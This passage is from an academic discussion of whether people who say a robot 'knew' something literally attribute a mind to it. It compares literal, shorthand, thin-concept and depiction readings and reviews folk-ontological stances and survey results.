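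A further difficulty is that participants treated the four statements much the same way for the company, Jarvis Ltd., as for the robot. If this shows that they literally believe the robot knows things, it shows the same about the company. Stuart and Kneer accept this and say that people attribute mental states to both. But many people who say that a company knew about a danger probably mean that somebody who worked there did. They can maintain that the company knew, and blame it, without believing that it has a mind of its own.

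The test also gives participants little reason to think again, which the moderate version requires. They can rate four similar sentences in a row without stopping to consider whether a robot can know anything. Fiala and colleagues' forced choice between "knew" and "identified" is a better test of whether people will downgrade, although people may have preferred "identified" simply because it better described what the robot did.

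### Four things "the robot knew" could mean

People can say that a robot "knew" something by a slip or out of sincere belief, but they can also choose the word deliberately without meaning that the robot has a mind like ours. At least four readings are possible, and they lead to different predictions.

| Reading | What people mean by "the robot knew" | What we would expect |
|---|---|---|
| Literal belief | It knew in the way that a person does | They insist that it really knew, and say that it has a mind |
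| Useful shorthand | It had the information and acted on it | They switch to a mechanical description if one is just as easy to use, and deny that it really knew |
| Thin concept | It really knew, but knowing does not require feeling | They insist that it really knew, even after learning that it feels nothing |
| Depiction | The character that the robot portrays knew | They accept the statement about the character, but deny it about the machine |

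The first reading, that most people think robots know things just as humans do, is hard to reconcile with the direct questions, where about 60 per cent of people denied that a robot has a mind. Some people may well think robots know things as humans do, but they would not show up in the averages.

The shorthand reading explains why people freely use mental words for machines they consider mindless. It explains moral judgments less well. Participants thought it more wrong for the robot to use the fertilizer when it knew about the pollution than when it didn't. If "knew" were only a figure of speech, it should not make this difference. But a defender of the shorthand reading can reply that "knew" stands for something real, such as a warning in the robot's data, and that people think worse of a robot that ignores a warning than of one that never received it.

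On the thin-concept reading, people mean what they say, but "know" implies less than a philosopher might expect. This fits the large gap between cognitive and emotional ratings, as well as the other farm experiment, in which giving the robot something like emotions made no detectable difference to whether people thought it knew about the risk. The reading might also apply to lying, if all Ken needs in order to lie is information that contradicts his statement and the goal of keeping the guest away. But people are reluctant to ascribe artistic intentions to a painting program, which suggests that not every mental concept is as thin as knowledge.

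The shorthand and thin-concept readings are difficult to tell apart because, on both, people mean that the robot has information and uses it. The readings differ on whether people think this is enough for real knowledge. Researchers would have to ask participants this directly, for example by having them choose between "Jarvis really knew" and "Jarvis did not really know, but it is convenient to say so". Even then, some people will have no opinion until they see the question.

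The psychologist Herbert Clark and the linguist Kerstin Fischer propose a fourth reading in *Social robots as depictions of social agents* (2023). They compare social robots to puppets and ventriloquists' dummies. A child can see that a hand puppet is made of cloth, but talks to the character it depicts. Clark and Fischer argue that people can likewise see that a robot is a machine and still pretend to interact with the character it depicts. A person can therefore say without contradiction that the robot is sad to see them go and that robots have no feelings, because the first statement is about the character and the second is about the machine.

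Clark and Fischer's proposal would explain Banks's results, because the tests involved the character, while the question about a mind was more likely to make people think of the machine. It works less well for machines that are not made to look or act like a character, such as self-driving cars. People still explain a self-driving car's behaviour by its goals and hold it more responsible than other AIs. The proposal is about social robots, so these cases do not refute it, but something else must explain them.

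Stories like those about Ken and Jarvis are a poor test of the depiction reading. Everyone in a story is a character, so readers pretend that the human receptionist exists too. To test the idea, researchers need a physical robot and questions that distinguish the character from the machine.

Soldiers have held funerals with full military honours for robots that worked alongside them. Koban and Banks cite this as a sign that people readily assign minds to machines, but the funerals don't show what the soldiers believed. They might have believed that they had lost a comrade with a mind, or they might equally have been honouring a character they had created together or marking what the machine had done for them.

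### Using the words and believing in the states

Datteri calls people's beliefs about whether a robot's mental states are real their folk-ontological stances. By Datteri's definition of attribution, people who say that Jarvis "knew" have attributed knowledge to him only if they believe that he had it. Someone might take any of several stances:

- A realist believes that Jarvis really knew.
- An eliminativist believes that robots have no mental states, so he did not know.
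- A reductionist thinks that "Jarvis knew" is true, but only because of something non-mental, such as an entry in his memory.
- A fictionalist thinks that he knew only within a story.
- An agnostic has no belief either way.

Datteri treats instrumentalism separately. Instrumentalists decide to assume that Jarvis knows something because this helps them predict what he will do. They can do this without believing it, just as people can accept a premise for the sake of argument.

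Of the four readings, literal belief is a form of realism, the depiction reading is close to fictionalism, and the shorthand reading covers both reductionists and instrumentalists. Someone with a thin concept of knowledge is also a realist, and differs from a reductionist only in thinking that a suitable entry in a robot's memory *is* knowledge. Participants who strongly agree that "Jarvis knew" could hold almost any of these views, and even an eliminativist might agree if the story describes Jarvis as knowing.

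The pilot study by Thellman and colleagues is one of the few attempts to measure these stances directly. Only three of 66 people said that today's robots have thoughts and intentions. The researchers avoided the words "mind" and "mental states" because people might take them to include feelings. If most people had a thin concept of thought, in which thinking is just processing information, we would expect more than three to say that robots think. Many who denied it explained that robots are programmed, or that they lack consciousness or a biological basis, so for them thinking apparently requires more than processing information. Knowing may still require less than thinking, but the study did not ask about knowledge.

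The wording may also have pushed people towards denying that robots have thoughts. They chose between the statements that robots "have thoughts and intentions" and that they "lack genuine thoughts and intentions". Someone who thinks that robots have thoughts of a limited kind could agree with both, and might find the second more accurate. People who chose the first often said that the answer depends on how you define thinking.

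Jarvis and Ken are not today's robots, however. They are fictional machines that make their own decisions, so a question about what robots could ever do is more relevant. When the researchers asked whether robots *can* have thoughts and intentions, now or in the future, 12 participants said yes, 20 did not know and 34 said no. Some of those who are sure that no existing robot knows anything could therefore believe quite literally that Jarvis does. (The second question also dropped the word "genuine", which may account for part of the change.)

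Thellman and colleagues then had participants consider 15 statements on questions such as whether insects can think and whether thinking requires a nervous system. Afterwards, 60 of the 66 gave the same answer as before about what robots can do. The researchers see this as a hint that people were reporting beliefs, since they would more readily revise assumptions adopted for convenience. But the statements gave them no new evidence about robots, so participants had little reason to revise beliefs or assumptions. The result does suggest that a few minutes' reflection will not change most people's minds about whether robots think.

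About half of these participants thought that no robot could ever have thoughts or intentions. But in the fertilizer experiment, participants who read that Jarvis knew about the pollution generally agreed that he did. The two groups came from different countries and answered different questions, so we can't subtract one figure from the other to find how many people say that a robot "knew" while believing that no robot can know anything. Researchers would have to ask the same people about both.
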